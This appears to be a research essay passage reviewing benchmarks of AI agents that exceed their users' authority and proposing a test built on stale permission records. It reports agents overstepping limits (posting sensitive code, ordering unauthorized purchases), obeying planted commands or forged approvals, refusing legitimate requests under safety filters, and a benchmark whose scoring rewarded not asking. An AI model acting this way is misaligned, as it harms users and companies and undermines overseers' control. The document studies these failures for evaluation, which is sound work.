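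An agent can also exceed the authority a legitimate user has given it. AuthorizationBench, the test in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measures this with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply there that includes sensitive code. It fixes the error, but nobody authorized it to post.

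Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three programs for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort level and program. Agents also repeated a sample of the tasks, with three tries at each. They overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 pairings of agent and task, so one clean run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

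Agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs when they faced an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction, a tempting item next to the one they were supposed to handle, or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden one. The rate was 17.6% when an attacker had planted a command or a forged approval.

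More reasoning did not help on average. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The effect varied by model, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate falling from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's rising from 16.2% to 19.6%. A company therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make its agent more careful about authority.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The rate was lower in runs with a question for every model and at both levels of effort, but this doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. Agents may have asked more often when the limits of a task were easy to notice. Also, in 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked and overstepped, it asked only after it had overstepped.

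Agents also ask the user less often when doing a task than when saying what they would do, so questioning them is a poor substitute for observing them at work. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and let them choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models then attempted the same tasks with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask the user less often during the tasks, and one model's rate dropped from 47.5% to 4.2%.

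### What if the records are wrong?

SudoBench and DeputyBench both assume that the records are right. Siu and colleagues exclude cases in which the software gives the model false information about identities or permissions. If either test included Dana's leftover permission, its answer key would count obeying her and refusing Omar as correct. An agent with a perfect score could therefore still make both errors that stale records cause.

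AuthorizationBench doesn't assume that everything an agent reads is true. Its agents may come across an expired instruction, outdated documentation or a forged approval. But the right answer in every case comes from a fixed description of what the user authorized, and a simulated user who always knows that answer replies to the agent's questions. No task depends on a company's mistaken record of an employee's authority. The main measure counts only overstepping, so it can't detect an agent that wrongly turns people away.

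A few tests include false or outdated information about what is allowed. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studied agents that keep notes on who may do what. One model read a company's history in stages and updated the notes, and another used only the notes to decide on later requests. In one case, a manager let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limited the permission to lunches. A purchasing system later listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The note-taking model treated that listing as a new permission, and the second model ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

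The notes wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. When they did, the second model carried out the request in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the notes, it carried out the request in one of 390 trials. The false notes caused the unauthorized actions, but the experiment doesn't show that agents ignore contrary evidence, because the second model had nothing else to consult.

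Attempts to make the notes safer often led agents to refuse legitimate requests. One filter kept a permission only if every source cited for it was entitled to grant it. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests that the agent carried out also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions whose notes also cited a colleague who couldn't grant them. Rebuilding the notes from the full history at regular intervals worked better. It reduced unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones on average. However, errors returned when misleading messages arrived after a rebuild, which is another reason for an agent to reread the finance director's email each time.

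Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested the opposite error, following a prohibition that no longer applied. An agent inherited six short notes about a business and could look up the sources of two. One of those two notes said that a certain discount had lost customers and that nobody should use it again, but a newer record had withdrawn that prohibition. The models looked up the note's source in only about a fifth of the trials and followed the outdated prohibition in about three-quarters.

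The models usually accepted the correction once they saw it. When the researcher used one of the two lookups to show them the right record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with it, compared with 34 of 150 when the models chose both lookups themselves. The prohibition seems to have discouraged checking, since the models looked up the note's source about two-thirds of the time when the same note contained no prohibition.

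In a follow-up experiment, a one-sentence instruction largely solved the problem by telling the models to prefer checking notes that stated a limit on an action they were considering. Showing them the date of the newest source record for each note had no clear effect. An entry showing that Omar has no permission may seem as settled as the note about the discount, and a similar instruction might prompt an agent to check it. But Nakayashiki's experiment concerned a business rule, and models may treat a person's authority differently.

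Other tests cover parts of the problem. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals while agents were working. Siu and colleagues planted fake permissions and author labels in documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs even though the true information was also available. *Era by Eon* (2026), a test of agents on company knowledge, includes questions with two conflicting records and a clue to which one the company relies on, but these questions concern facts such as the value of a sale. None of these tests gives an agent a false company record of an employee's authority and a way to discover that it is false.

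### A test with stale records

Such a test could combine these methods. The design described here is an inference from the evidence above, and it is untested. The same person sends the same request to change a supplier's bank details in four worlds:

| World | Permission list | Whom the finance director last appointed | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct permission | Allows the change | The requester | The agent makes the change |
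| Excessive permission | Allows the change | Somebody else | The agent refuses and names the person now in charge |
| Missing permission | Doesn't allow it | The requester | The agent gets the director's confirmation, then makes the change |
| Correct denial | Doesn't allow it | Somebody else | The agent refuses |

SudoBench's pairs of employee requests correspond to "correct permission" and "correct denial", so an agent that only follows the permission list would pass every pair. The new test would instead pair worlds that have the same list, matching "correct permission" with "excessive permission" and "missing permission" with "correct denial". An agent that only follows the list would then get half the worlds right but pass no pairs.

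The four worlds also make it possible to change the list while keeping the truth the same. If an agent refuses in "correct denial" but acts in "excessive permission", the leftover permission misled it. Cerruti and colleagues used the same reasoning when they corrected the notes and tried each request again.

The researchers would need a reliable way to determine who really has authority. They could write a hidden history of every authorized decision and use software to generate the company's records from it, with realistic delays. Suppose the director appoints Omar on March 3 and HR records the appointment on March 20. In a test that takes place on March 10, the records for both Omar and Dana would be out of date.

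The history has to show who granted each permission and what it depended on. *ResidualAuth* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that has scheduled a data export on behalf of a manager. Once the company withdraws the manager's permission, the export must stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may continue if someone else independently granted it. Likewise, if the finance director had separately asked Dana to handle bank details until the end of the month, she would keep that authority after losing her old post. An agent couldn't distinguish these cases from a list of who can currently do what.

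Some versions of the test should include a record that settles the matter, such as the director's announcement. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) offers a useful method for writing them. It uses pairs of cases with the same statement and later task, which differ only in whether the statement came from someone who could authorize the action. Similarly, the message "Omar now runs accounts payable" could come from the finance director in one version and from a colleague repeating a rumour in another. The test should also list the requester's department both in a directory that the agent may open and in a personnel file that it may not, so that researchers can detect premature reads.

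In other versions, no record should reveal the truth. Only the finance director would know, and the agent would have to ask.

### How to score acting, asking and refusing

A test in which agents should ask questions has to provide answers. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined BFCL, a widely used test of agents in which some tasks leave out information so that the agent should ask for it. The test never scored the turn on which the agent should have asked, and its scripted user ignored questions. Adding one line that told GPT-5.4 not to ask raised its official score on these tasks and on the matching complete ones by 13.5 to 23.5 percentage points, but did not detectably improve its ability to tell when it had enough information to act.

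In the stale-record test, a simulated director should answer questions based on the hidden history. Dana should also answer questions and sincerely say that she has the authority, so that asking only her doesn't help the agent. In some versions, the director should be away and a named deputy available.

The test should continue after the answer, because an agent may ask a good question and then fail to finish the job. In Pochampally's experiment, a plain "yes" settled 97.5% of simple permission questions, but it worked much less reliably when the agent asked for permission and a fact in the same question.

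For each run, the researchers would record whether the agent acted, asked or refused, whom it asked, and whether it opened any protected record. They could then apply the losses from the earlier example: $200,000 for an unauthorized change to bank details and $1,000 for a wrongful refusal, or $10 and $40 for a note, with each question costing $20. If the four worlds are equally common and the director always answers correctly, simple strategies have these average losses per request:

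| Strategy | Pairs passed | Loss on bank details | Loss on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | None | $100,000 | $5 |
| Always refuse | None | $500 | $20 |
| Follow the permission list | None | $50,250 | $12.50 |
| Always ask the director | All | $20 | $20 |
| Ask about bank details, act on notes | All for bank details, none for notes | $20 | $5 |

The last strategy has the lowest expected loss, although it fails every pair that involves a note. The researchers should therefore report the pairs passed and the expected losses. The pairs show whether an agent can tell who has authority, and the losses show whether it makes the effort to find out only when the answer matters. They should report premature reads separately, because the harm depends on what the record contains.

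Half of the permission entries in this test are false, which is far more than in most companies. A company can reweight the results to match its own records. Suppose 90% of the requests it receives involve a correct permission, 4% an excessive one, 4% a missing one and 2% a correct denial. An agent that followed the list would cost the company an average of $8,040 per request to change bank details, almost entirely because of the excessive permissions.

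Training agents on a test with so many false records might also teach them to distrust every record. The test should include many routine requests where the records are right, and the results should show how often the agent interrupts someone unnecessarily. An agent that asks the director about every August closing would do well on the stale records but would also ask needlessly when the records are right.

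The researchers should vary one detail at a time, such as the age of the list, the number of copies of the same mistake, or the title in the requester's signature. They would also need many runs to measure rare errors. If an agent made no unauthorized changes in 600 independent runs with an excessive permission, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true error rate was below about 0.5%. At a 0.5% error rate, the expected loss from each unauthorized request to change bank details could still reach $1,000.
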